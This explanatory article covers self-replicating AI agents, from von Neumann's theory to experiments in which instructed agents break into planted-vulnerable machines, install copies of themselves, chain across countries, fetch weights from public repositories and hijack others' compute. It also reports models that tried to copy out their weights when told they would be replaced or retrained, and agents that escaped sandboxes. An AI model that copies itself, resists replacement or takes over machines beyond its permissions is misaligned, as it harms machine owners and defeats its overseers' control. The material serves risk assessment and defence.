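# Self-replicating AI agents and how their populations would diversify

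## What a self-replicating artificial agent is

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can make a working copy of itself without a person carrying out the steps, and whose copies can do the same. Most of the ideas for thinking about such systems come from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce, and from evolutionary biology, which explains what happens to populations of things that reproduce. Both are relevant to the paper *Evolvable AI*, which examines the technical and ecological conditions under which AI systems could evolve, meaning that variants of them reproduce, pass on their differences and spread at unequal rates.

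The worry is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were "creating our own successors", though he granted that machines still depended on people to reproduce.

### The parts of an agent

Most AI agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds, and developers store them in a file. To run the model, other software has to load this file onto suitable chips and do the calculations.

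A language model only outputs text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, gives the model a set of tools, finds commands in its output, runs them and feeds the results back as new text. For example, if a user wants last month's invoices in one folder, the model outputs a command to list the files, and the harness runs it and returns the list. The model then outputs a command to move some of them, and the process repeats until the job is done.

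The agent also includes instructions from its developer or user, which the harness adds to the model's input at every step. Many harnesses also keep memory files, where the agent writes notes for later sessions. Together, the instructions and notes give the model a persona, a more or less stable character. Of two instances with the same weights, one can behave as a patient tutor and the other as a brusque stock trader. A different model given the tutor's text becomes an agent with a similar character but different abilities.

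### Von Neumann's description

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann described how a machine that builds things from blueprints could build a copy of itself. This seems impossible because the blueprint is part of the machine, so it would have to include a drawing of itself, and that drawing a smaller one, without end. Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of simple parts float, of about a dozen kinds. He asked whether someone could assemble an object from these parts that, once in the reservoir, would build others exactly like itself.

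His construction uses three machines and an instruction. Machine $A$ builds whatever an instruction describes. Machine $B$ copies any instruction without interpreting it. Machine $C$ has $A$ build the object described in the instruction, then has $B$ copy the instruction, places the copy inside the new object and releases it. The three machines together form a machine $D$, which is described by an instruction $I_D$. This instruction describes the three machines and the slot that holds an instruction, but not the instruction in the slot. When $I_D$ is inserted into $D$, $A$ builds a second $D$, $B$ copies $I_D$, and $C$ puts the copy into the second machine's slot, so there are now two complete machines.

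The machine avoids the regress by using the description $I_D$ twice. $A$ interprets it in order to build, and $B$ copies it without interpreting it. Von Neumann stressed that $D$ already exists when $B$ copies $I_D$ and that adding the copy doesn't change $D$, so there is no vicious circle. He compared the description to a gene and $B$'s copying to the duplication of genetic material, in a lecture he gave about five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

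The scheme also allows evolution. Suppose the instruction describes $D$ plus another device, $F$, that has nothing to do with copying. An error in the passage on $D$ will usually be lethal, because the offspring can no longer build or copy properly. If the error is in the passage on $F$, the offspring still reproduce, but they build a different device, $F'$, and their own offspring inherit the change. Von Neumann cared about this more than about copying. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he set aside crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and wanted machines that could also undergo heritable mutations, because he hoped that machines able to evolve would grow complex enough to solve hard engineering problems. He thought that machines above a certain threshold of complexity could make their equals or something more complicated, while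 those below it could only make things simpler than themselves.

An agent that copies its weight file follows roughly the same scheme. The operating system's copy command duplicates the file without interpreting it, as $B$ does. The software that loads the file turns the same bytes into a working model, which is close to the job of $A$, and the agent's sequence of commands plays the part of $C$. The analogy is loose because $I_D$ describes the builder and the copier, whereas a weight file contains neither the loading software nor the copy command. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) adds that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, so it cannot recite its own description. An agent with a command line and access to the file system does not need to, because it can copy the file without being able to write out its contents.

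### What a copy contains

"The AI copied itself" can mean at least three different things, and they have little in common beyond the phrase.

An agent may copy its weight file. Copying takes few resources and, unless something goes wrong, produces an identical file, so the new model has all the abilities of the old one. It does not have the old agent's instructions or memories unless the agent copies those too, and it needs a harness and a machine powerful enough to run it.

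An agent may instead copy the text that defines its persona, which consists of instructions, memory files, and perhaps a few documents on how it should behave. This text is tiny compared with the weights, and an agent can send it elsewhere even without access to its own weight file. The receiving model may be another instance of the same model or another company's model. The copy keeps the original's character and record of past events, but its abilities depend on the model that runs it.

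Finally, an agent may train a new model on the output of the old one. Developers routinely do this, usually to get a smaller and cheaper model, and call it distillation. The child starts from random weights or another model's weights and learns to imitate its parent, so it resembles the parent without being an exact copy. Hintze has built small language models that train their own offspring in roughly this way, which takes far more computation per copy than duplicating a file.

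A model's weights and its persona can be copied entirely independently. A lineage of weight files could take on hundreds of personas in succession, and a persona could remain in use after the model on which it first appeared is gone. Any claim about what AI copies inherit, or how fast they spread, therefore depends on which kind of copy is meant.

### Processes that resemble self-replication

When a company serves a popular model, it runs many instances at once and starts more when demand rises. This is not self-replication, because a person or a scheduling program makes the copies and the agent's own actions play no part. But the weights are still a replicator in the broad sense used by biologists and philosophers, which covers anything whose structure may be copied, by itself or by others, and that influences how often this happens. A model that customers like ends up on more machines than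 one they dislike, even if it never touches its own files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the replicator, which passes on its structure, from the interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and so makes some replicators spread more than others. For AI, the natural reading is that weights and persona text are replicators and the running agent is the interactor. Butler similarly suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals.

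Self-improvement is different from self-replication. An agent that rewrites its instructions, or fine-tunes its own weights and discards the old ones, changes without adding to the number of agents. The two processes overlap when an agent makes an altered successor and both keep running, because the population then gains an agent that differs from the original.

Genetic algorithms look the most like evolution, but they don't involve self-replication. An outside program keeps a list of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Hintze gives the example of bus schedules, which transport planners can breed this way even though the schedules don't copy themselves. The same is true of most work in which researchers evolve neural networks, and of systems in which a language model supplies variation by proposing changes to a program, while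 an outside loop keeps the best version and reproduces it.

Most researchers use "replication" and "reproduction" interchangeably, according to Sipper's survey of the field, *Self-Replication*. Sipper himself reserves "reproduction" for the evolutionary process, in which mutation and the mixing of parents' traits produce variety.

### Dependence on machines the agent did not build

An AI agent doesn't make the chips, electricity, operating system or network it depends on. Why call it a self-replicator rather than something that human infrastructure copies?

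Hintze replies that no known organism would pass such a test. A virus has no metabolism or replication machinery of its own and uses those of the cell it infects. Humans need a mate, and they need amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Von Neumann's automaton uses parts that happen to float past. All of these depend on surroundings that work in a particular way, yet biologists still accept that viruses evolve.

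This seems right, but if the environment may supply anything, a sheet of paper in a photocopier is a self-replicator too. Von Neumann faced the same difficulty when he chose his elementary parts. In a passage that *From Idea to Reality* quotes, he warned that if the parts are too large and too complex, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". An agent does very little of the copying if its host offers a single command that duplicates the whole agent. It does much more if it has to find its own files, get access to a second computer, transfer everything, install the missing software and start the new instance, even though it made none of the hardware. Self-replication therefore comes in degrees, and the useful question is which steps the agent performs and which its surroundings perform for it.

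Hintze's experiments suggest a way to distinguish self-replicating agents from programs that are copied by something else. The software environment in these experiments runs the programs and does the sampling, but it applies the same rules to every replicator, never inspects what a replicator carries and never determines what an offspring will be. A genetic algorithm doesn't meet the last condition, because an outside program makes the offspring.

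A replicator's dependence on its surroundings affects where it can persist. Ecologists call the set of resources and conditions that sustain a kind of organism its niche. An agent's niche would have to include fast chips, power, and a way to access them, whether paid or stolen. Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying the environment in which it operates.

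### Lewontin's three conditions

Replication is only part of what evolution by natural selection requires. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, wrote what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the requirements:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
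- **Differences in reproduction.** Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity.** There is a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. In a later version, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin calls the conditions necessary as well as sufficient. He states them without reference to genes, cells or life. He names cultural inheritance as one possible mechanism of inheritance, and holds that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. This is why researchers could later observe natural selection among short computer programs in the artificial worlds Tierra and Avida.

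His smallest example is a test tube. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme, which the RNA did not make itself, occasionally made mistakes, so variants appeared. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes, while one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes. If one molecule in a thousand is resistant at the start and both kinds grow unchecked at those rates, then after 41 minutes the original has doubled ten times and the variant about twenty times, and the variant makes up roughly three fifths of the total. Without the substance, both kinds doubled every minute, so their proportions would have stayed the same.

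Heredity is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents in traits that affect reproduction. In the example, resistant molecules produce resistant molecules. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that can themselves reproduce, so an agent that starts a hundred broken copies has a fitness of zero. Selection is the change in a population that follows when some variants leave more offspring than others. Drift is change in heritable traits that selection doesn't govern, as when phrases that nothing depends on in an instruction file get garbled over many rounds of rewriting.

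*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) maps each of these notions onto AI systems. Inherited model or agent configurations correspond to heritable characteristics, and choosing among candidate models by evaluation corresponds to differences in reproductive success. On this reading, AI development already involves something like selection, with evaluation playing the role that the environment plays in biology.

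Hintze concludes that a language model that replicates by copying its own file does not evolve. Suppose one agent makes a thousand exact copies of its weight file, and each copy does the same. Copies on fast machines will leave more descendants than copies on slow ones, but their offspring don't inherit this advantage because they may land on any machine. The weights remain the same after any number of generations.

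That is correct for a single lineage of bare weight files, but too strong as a claim about populations of agents. Lewontin points out that selection occurs even between two bacterial strains that grow in more broth than they can use, provided they divide at different speeds. Similarly, if two different AI models each copied themselves perfectly, the faster one would take a growing share of the total until there was hardly any variation left to select. Agents with identical weights can also vary if they write different notes into their memory files, and their copies inherit that variation if they receive those files. Such agents would meet Lewontin's remaining condition if some of the notes led to more copies than others.

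## Whether AI systems can copy themselves, and what limits their spread

Agents with different memory files can only leave unequal numbers of copies if they can make copies in the first place. News reports about self-replicating AI often run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- An AI system can copy its own files and start the copy when someone tells it to.
- It can do so on a machine that nobody gave it.
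- It can keep the copies running.
- It would do any of this without an instruction.

Experiments since December 2024 provide good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves when instructed to. The evidence that they can copy themselves onto machines they weren't given dates from 2026 and comes from poorly defended targets. There is very little evidence on whether copies could keep running while people tried to remove them. Models have tried to copy themselves without being told to, but in situations that researchers designed to provoke it.

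### Copying on instruction

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, whose weight files anyone can download, to copy themselves. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) produced a separate, working copy in 50% of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion did so in 90%. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, so Llama's five successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The article also stresses that the models were following instructions, so the result is not evidence that they would copy themselves unasked.

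According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the Fudan paper, the models fell short of the threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The term comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose team later became METR. It refers to the combined ability to acquire resources, make copies, and adapt to novel challenges outside the laboratory. The Fudan models copied themselves and recovered from errors along the way, but they didn't have to acquire resources because the researchers had supplied the computer.

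Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) broke self-replication into parts and tested each separately in *RepliBench*, a suite of 86 tasks in 20 families made at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing copies on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI reported that the models easily navigated computing providers' websites but were weak at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines.

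By late 2025, success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Scores on parts of a task also overstate how often a model would complete the whole task. If a replication took four steps and a model completed each one 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts.

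### Copying onto machines that nobody provided

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence within each run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a named computer and set up a working copy of its model and harness there. The agent had to find the one weakness planted in the target. Nobody intervened during a run, and a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments with different targets and prompt wordings.

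The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion parameters. Their results measure skill at replication, although the model they copied was another company's. The table gives the results of Air and colleagues for the first target and adds the rate when refusals are counted as failures.

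| Model | Weights it installed | Runs without refusal / all runs | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 / 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 / 26 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 / 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 / 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 / 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
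| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 / 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 / 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 / 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 / 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 / 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The most surprising result is probably that of Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip but did better than another Qwen model more than four times its size. It scored 33%, though the sample is small and the 95% interval is about 22% to 47%.

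Most of the failures came after the agent had broken into the target. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but ended with a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 also got in every time and usually transferred the weights, but its copies mostly didn't respond. So at least among the Claude models, nearly all of the improvement in the success rate, from 6% to 81%, came from moving very large files and getting unfamiliar software to run. Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs when it handed the copying to a second agent, which often failed to start or couldn't find the model files. Air and colleagues had not tuned the harness for any of the models and expect that a better one would raise the success rates.

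A working copy may still be unable to copy itself, so Air and colleagues also tested chains, in which each copy tries to make the next. In the first version, they saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B as the copying agent had left it, started it as the new attacker, and gave it a different target. Among runs in which the model didn't refuse, 9% produced another working copy at the second step and 6% did at the third.

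In the second version, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each step exploited a different weakness and passed along the original prompt. When the researchers stopped the experiment after 2 hours and 41 minutes, four computers were running the model, including the first. This shows that an unattended chain is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed. If each step worked a third of the time, three in a row would work about once in 27 attempts.

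Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) points out that the flaws in the target computers were planted deliberately. Air and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their targets had none of the defences a company would normally run, kept login details where real systems rarely keep them, and had chips powerful enough for the model. The agent was also given the name of its target. Outside the laboratory it would have to find one, and they think the most likely bottleneck is finding machines that are reachable, weakly defended and equipped with the right chips. These conditions seriously limit what the percentages mean outside the laboratory. Under them, the study showed agents breaking into a machine and installing a full copy of their model that could do the same again. Earlier studies had either given the agent access to the target or tested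 break-ins separately from copying.

A second experiment had more targets and ran for longer. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into an isolated network of 33 machines fifteen times, for seven days each time. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the agent took control of 23.1 machines on average and replicated to 20.4, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations. The researchers had built the network to be vulnerable and made no attempt at stealth.

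Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who covered the experiment in his newsletter Import AI, calculates that a single attempt succeeded about 37% of the time. He multiplies the success rates of the steps, which were about 80% for spotting a weakness, 53% for using it and 88% for installing the copy with ready-made helper tools. The agents still ended up on well over half of the machines because any copy still running could return to a difficult target until something worked. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* attributes this persistence to the lack of any single point of failure. Such persistence is a large part of why a population can sustain itself despite a mediocre success rate.

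### Small models on household devices

The machines in the Palisade study are expensive and fairly rare. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what hostile users could do with AI models, published a report on whether replicators could manage with cheap machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Anthropic tested the components separately.

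Part of spreading is getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a good home computer, managed this on eight of nine kinds of machine, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and a Google data-centre chip. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B, across fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-token paragraph would take about thirteen minutes.

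The other ability self-replication requires is moving from machine to machine. Anthropic tested this on eight simulated Android devices that were deliberately left accessible. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, set up a working model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices, a far smaller model that could not have continued the process. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

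Models that can do the job are therefore too large for the devices. Anthropic said it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. But its report, quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, forecasts that small models will match the required ability "by the end of this year" if they keep improving at their historical rate.

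That forecast extends the trend in a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to one skill, and the two may not improve together. It is still plausible, because Qwen3.6-27B is already within the size range Anthropic has in mind and replicated itself in Palisade's tests, though on a data-centre chip and with a harness suited to long jobs. Even a capable enough small model would be very slow on a TV box. Anthropic estimates that setting up the software for one new copy would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model.

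### Keeping the copies running

A copy matters little if it soon disappears. In 2025, AISI found that models were weak at keeping access to machines, and newer experiments have not really tested this ability. Air and colleagues ended their chain once the fourth machine was running. Guan and colleagues let theirs run for a week, long enough to show that copies can outlast the failure of individual attempts. But their laboratory network was built to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show whether copies could last a month on machines whose owners are trying to take them back.

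Once running, a copy that carries its own weights needs nothing from the machine it came from, so there is no central point to switch off. Anthropic makes the same argument about its hypothetical household replicators, though it allows that they might spread slowly, "with a doubling time of days" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*). The copies that GLM-5.2 installed still depended on the server that hosted GLM-5.2, and would have stopped spreading as soon as someone turned it off.

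### Copying without an instruction

In all of the experiments so far, a person told the agent to replicate. Air and colleagues collect evidence from other groups on whether a model would choose to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control over a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. When Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that they were about to be replaced, some tried to copy their weights to another server. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which stated that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training.

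In each case the researchers had supplied a reason and an opportunity to copy. Air and colleagues think that current systems may lack any lasting motivation to replicate, and AISI reported no evidence of spontaneous attempts in its tests. But models have left test environments without permission. Air and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found real weaknesses and got out of its sandbox, a sealed-off area for tests, though it did not copy any weights. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also escaped their sandbox and left notes for one another. These events aren't instances of self-replication, but they make it harder to argue that models only do what someone asks.

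An AI model can spread without having a goal of its own to do so. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. A person only has to start the chain once, as the Palisade researchers did, because each copy passes the instruction to the next.

### When copying becomes growth

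Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by the number of people that each case infects, and the same arithmetic works for agents. Let $R$ be the number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If a copy makes $a$ attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability $s$, then

$$R = a \times s.$$

One founder has on average $R^g$ descendants in generation $g$, so the population grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, each copy needs to average more than three attempts for the population to grow. Because the 33% is uncertain, the true threshold could be anywhere from just over two attempts to nearly five.

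Qwen3.5-122B, with a 6% success rate at the third step of its chain, would need sixteen attempts. It would need about seventy if refusals count as failures, since it refused in 327 of 421 runs at that step. Whether refusals should count depends on their effect, because a copy that can start again after refusing loses a few minutes, but one that refuses every time has no descendants.

Growth on average doesn't protect a small population from bad luck. Suppose each copy makes four attempts at one chance in three and is then removed, so that $R = 4/3$. A founder fails all four times with probability $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%, and a founder that succeeds may have offspring that all fail. The probability $q$ that the whole line dies out satisfies

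$$q = \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}q\right)^4,$$

because each attempt must either fail or start a line that itself dies out. The solution is about 0.43. More than two in five such outbreaks would fizzle out without anyone noticing that they had been on course to grow.

Each replication in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, which would give a copy time for 240 to 480 attempts one after another. At a 33% success rate, $R$ would be between 80 and 160. This estimate is too high, mainly because the copy would run out of suitable machines long before it ran out of time. An intruder that moves 100 gigabytes and occupies an expensive chip is also easier to notice than a typical one.

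Suppose there are $M$ usable machines and copies occupy $N$ of them. Attempts on occupied machines produce nothing new, so the effective value of $R$ falls to $R(1 - N/M)$. Growth stops when this reaches 1, at a ceiling of

$$K = M\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

With $R = 4/3$ the copies would level off at a quarter of the usable machines, and with $R = 80$ at nearly all of them. This assumes that a machine is open to copies again once its owner has cleaned it. If owners also fix the weakness, $M$ itself shrinks and the outbreak can burn out entirely. On the way to the ceiling, the population follows the logistic equation,

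$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the growth rate while machines are still plentiful.

An observer can learn almost nothing about a population's upper limit from its early growth. If a single copy's descendants double every day at first and there is room for 10,000, unchecked doubling would give 128 copies after a week, and the logistic equation gives 126. After 13 days the figures are 8,192 and about 4,500. After 20 days unchecked doubling would give more than a million, while the logistic equation gives about 9,900, with hardly any further growth.

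Both $R$ and $K$ can change. In Anthropic's tests, instances of Qwen3.5-9B that read notes from earlier instances raised their success rate from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends. If the number of attempts stays the same, that nearly doubles $R$.

### Hardware and bandwidth

The number of machines that can hold a copy limits how far an AI system can spread. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model needs two H100s, which are data-centre chips. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, an older chip. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, but they expect that fraction to grow as models shrink and more companies install them.

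Not every machine in a population needs to hold a model, however. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, captured machines with suitable chips ran the model for later copies, and machines without such chips ran only the lighter software. A few powerful machines can therefore support many weaker ones, but this requires steady traffic between them, and the population loses its model if someone finds and shuts down those few.

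A fleet made up only of weak machines would have little computing power. Anthropic considered a hypothetical fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that numbered more than two million at its peak. At fifteen devices per model, the fleet could run about 133,000 instances of Gemma4-26B, together matching the output of roughly 40 H100 chips. Tom's Hardware is also skeptical, calculating that at 28 hours per setup, infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work.

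That total is about right, but it is misleading as a measure of delay because the copies would share the work. Getting from one copy to two million takes 21 doublings, which would take under 25 days if a single machine could hold a copy, every setup succeeded and nobody removed any copies. These assumptions all favor fast spread, but the calculation shows that the population could grow quickly even if each replication is slow. A better reason for calm is that the resulting fleet would have little computing power.

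The weights also have to travel. A file of 119 gigabytes is 952 gigabits, so at 100 megabits a second

$$\frac{952{,}000 \text{ megabits}}{100 \text{ megabits per second}} = 9{,}520 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 2.6 hours. On a fast data-centre link of one gigabit a second it takes 16 minutes, and on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second it takes more than 13 hours. A sender on the 100-megabit line can deliver at most nine copies a day, however skilled it is. A persona, at around 50 kilobytes of text by the estimate in *Personality Self-Replicators*, crosses the same line in a few thousandths of a second.

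Large transfers are easy to notice, and so are new model servers and chips that suddenly run at full load. Air and colleagues consider detection possible in principle, but complicated because companies that work with AI move such files and start such servers every day. Some of their agents avoided transferring the weights between machines by downloading them from Hugging Face, a public model repository, which nobody had suggested. Such a download doesn't use the sender's connection, but someone could still notice it at the repository.

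### Paying for the computing

An agent might also rent machines instead of breaking into them, and it could then keep running as long as it earned more than its computing costs. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour and for two H100s at $5 to $8. To cover its rent, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 would have to earn $24 to $48 a day, and a copy of Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s would have to earn $120 to $192.

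To multiply, a copy has to earn more than its rent. Suppose it earns $w$ dollars an hour, pays $c$ in rent, and needs $S$ in savings to set up another copy. It can then afford a new copy every $S/(w-c)$ hours. If it earns $3, pays $2 and needs $48, enough for the new copy's first day of rent, it can afford one every two days. If earnings fall to $2.10, each new copy takes twenty days, and at $2 the population stops growing. Earnings would presumably fall as more copies offered the same service to the same customers, so demand would limit the population much as the supply of machines does in the logistic equation. None of the experiments described here required copies to cover their own costs, and whether current models could do so honestly for months is an open question.

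An agent's operators can avoid the cost of running it by stealing computing power. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described a malicious agent that they had caught with a decoy server posing as an unprotected AI service. The agent searches for other people's AI models and runs its own work on them, which lets its operators "shift that cost onto the victim", as the researchers put it in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. It also installs software that mines cryptocurrency on captured machines. Symantec says the design appears self-sustaining, "with each compromise capable of funding the next", in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

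Criminals built the agent as a tool; it did not set itself up, and it borrows models instead of copying weights. The decoy never executed the agent's tools, and Symantec does not report how many break-ins succeeded. Still, the agent was found outside a laboratory, and its rent is close to zero, so almost any income would be a surplus.

In November 2024, METR used the term "rogue replication" for the danger of agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. It treated this as a separate threat from other ways of losing control over AI. Since then, the success rate of Claude models on the Palisade task has risen from 6% for the May 2025 release to 81% for the February 2026 release. Open-weight models can now perform the same task, so a replicator doesn't have to steal a company's secret weights. METR has also changed its assessment of the models inside AI companies. According to Robert Wiblin,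 who interviews researchers for the 80,000 Hours podcast, it concluded in May 2026 that they had the means, motive and opportunity for small rogue deployments.

Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stricter safeguards, at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for them. According to Air and colleagues, the October 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" and the 2026 version removed it from the list of triggers. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

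### The record of computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, are the nearest precedent, and they spread far faster than anything described above. Slammer, a 376-byte worm, appeared in January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and most of the roughly 75,000 machines it reached were infected within ten minutes. Its growth slowed partly because its own traffic clogged the networks. An agent that carries 119 gigabytes is more than 300 million times as large, so bandwidth will limit its spread from the first copy, rather than after tens of thousands of copies as with Slammer.

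The last copies of a worm are also hard to remove. Conficker began to spread in late 2008, after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, and it was still on large numbers of machines years later because their owners never installed the fix. Household devices have an even worse record, since few people think to update a camera or a TV box. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of them in 2016, and Kimwolf reached its two million without a language model. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the threat Anthropic describes is less novel than it seems, and these cases are a good reason to take that view seriously. If ordinary malware can already take over the same devices within minutes, a criminal gains little by replacing it with a self-replicating AI that needs a day or more for each.

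A language model makes a worm more flexible. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, relied on weaknesses its makers had chosen in advance, and Guan and colleagues point out that patching those weaknesses was enough to halt it. Their own agent worked out a separate approach for each machine and used some weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, so no single patch would have stopped it. Tom's Hardware considers a pure AI worm less practical than a hybrid that uses conventional code for routine work and a model for cases the code can't handle.

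Defenders would still have most of their usual tools. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and patching all cut the paths along which an adaptive worm spreads. These measures lower the success rate, the number of attempts and the number of usable machines in the arithmetic above, and they only have to bring $R$ below 1 to end an outbreak. If a clean-up falls short of this, the surviving copies are unlikely to be a random sample of the earlier population.

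## How copies inherit and vary

Copies that survive a clean-up can pass on an advantage only if they differ from the others in something their offspring inherit. Software may lack such differences, because a computer can copy a file exactly. A population of agents with the same weights, instructions and memory doesn't evolve, even if some agents reproduce more than others. Organisms don't have this problem, because none of them copies its DNA perfectly.

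### Errors in copied files

Could accidental errors supply the differences? The 119-gigabyte weight file of Qwen3.5-122B contains about 952 billion bits. Suppose that one bit in $10^{15}$ comes out wrong. This rate is an assumption, since real rates depend on the disks and networks. The expected number of errors per copy is then

$$952 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-15} \approx 0.00095,$$

so about one copy in 1,050 has a wrong bit. In most cases that would slightly change one of the model's 122 billion parameters, and nobody would notice any difference in behaviour.

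Copying software can also compare checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole file, and it almost always changes if the file does. An altered file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing a 32-bit checksum, so a bad copy would go undetected about once in 4.5 trillion copies. If the true error rate were a thousand times higher than assumed, a bad copy would still go undetected only about once in 7 billion copies. Longer checksums, which are common, make the chance negligible for any population that could exist. A replicator that checks its copies and resends the bad ones therefore has a mutation rate of practically zero.

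### The error threshold

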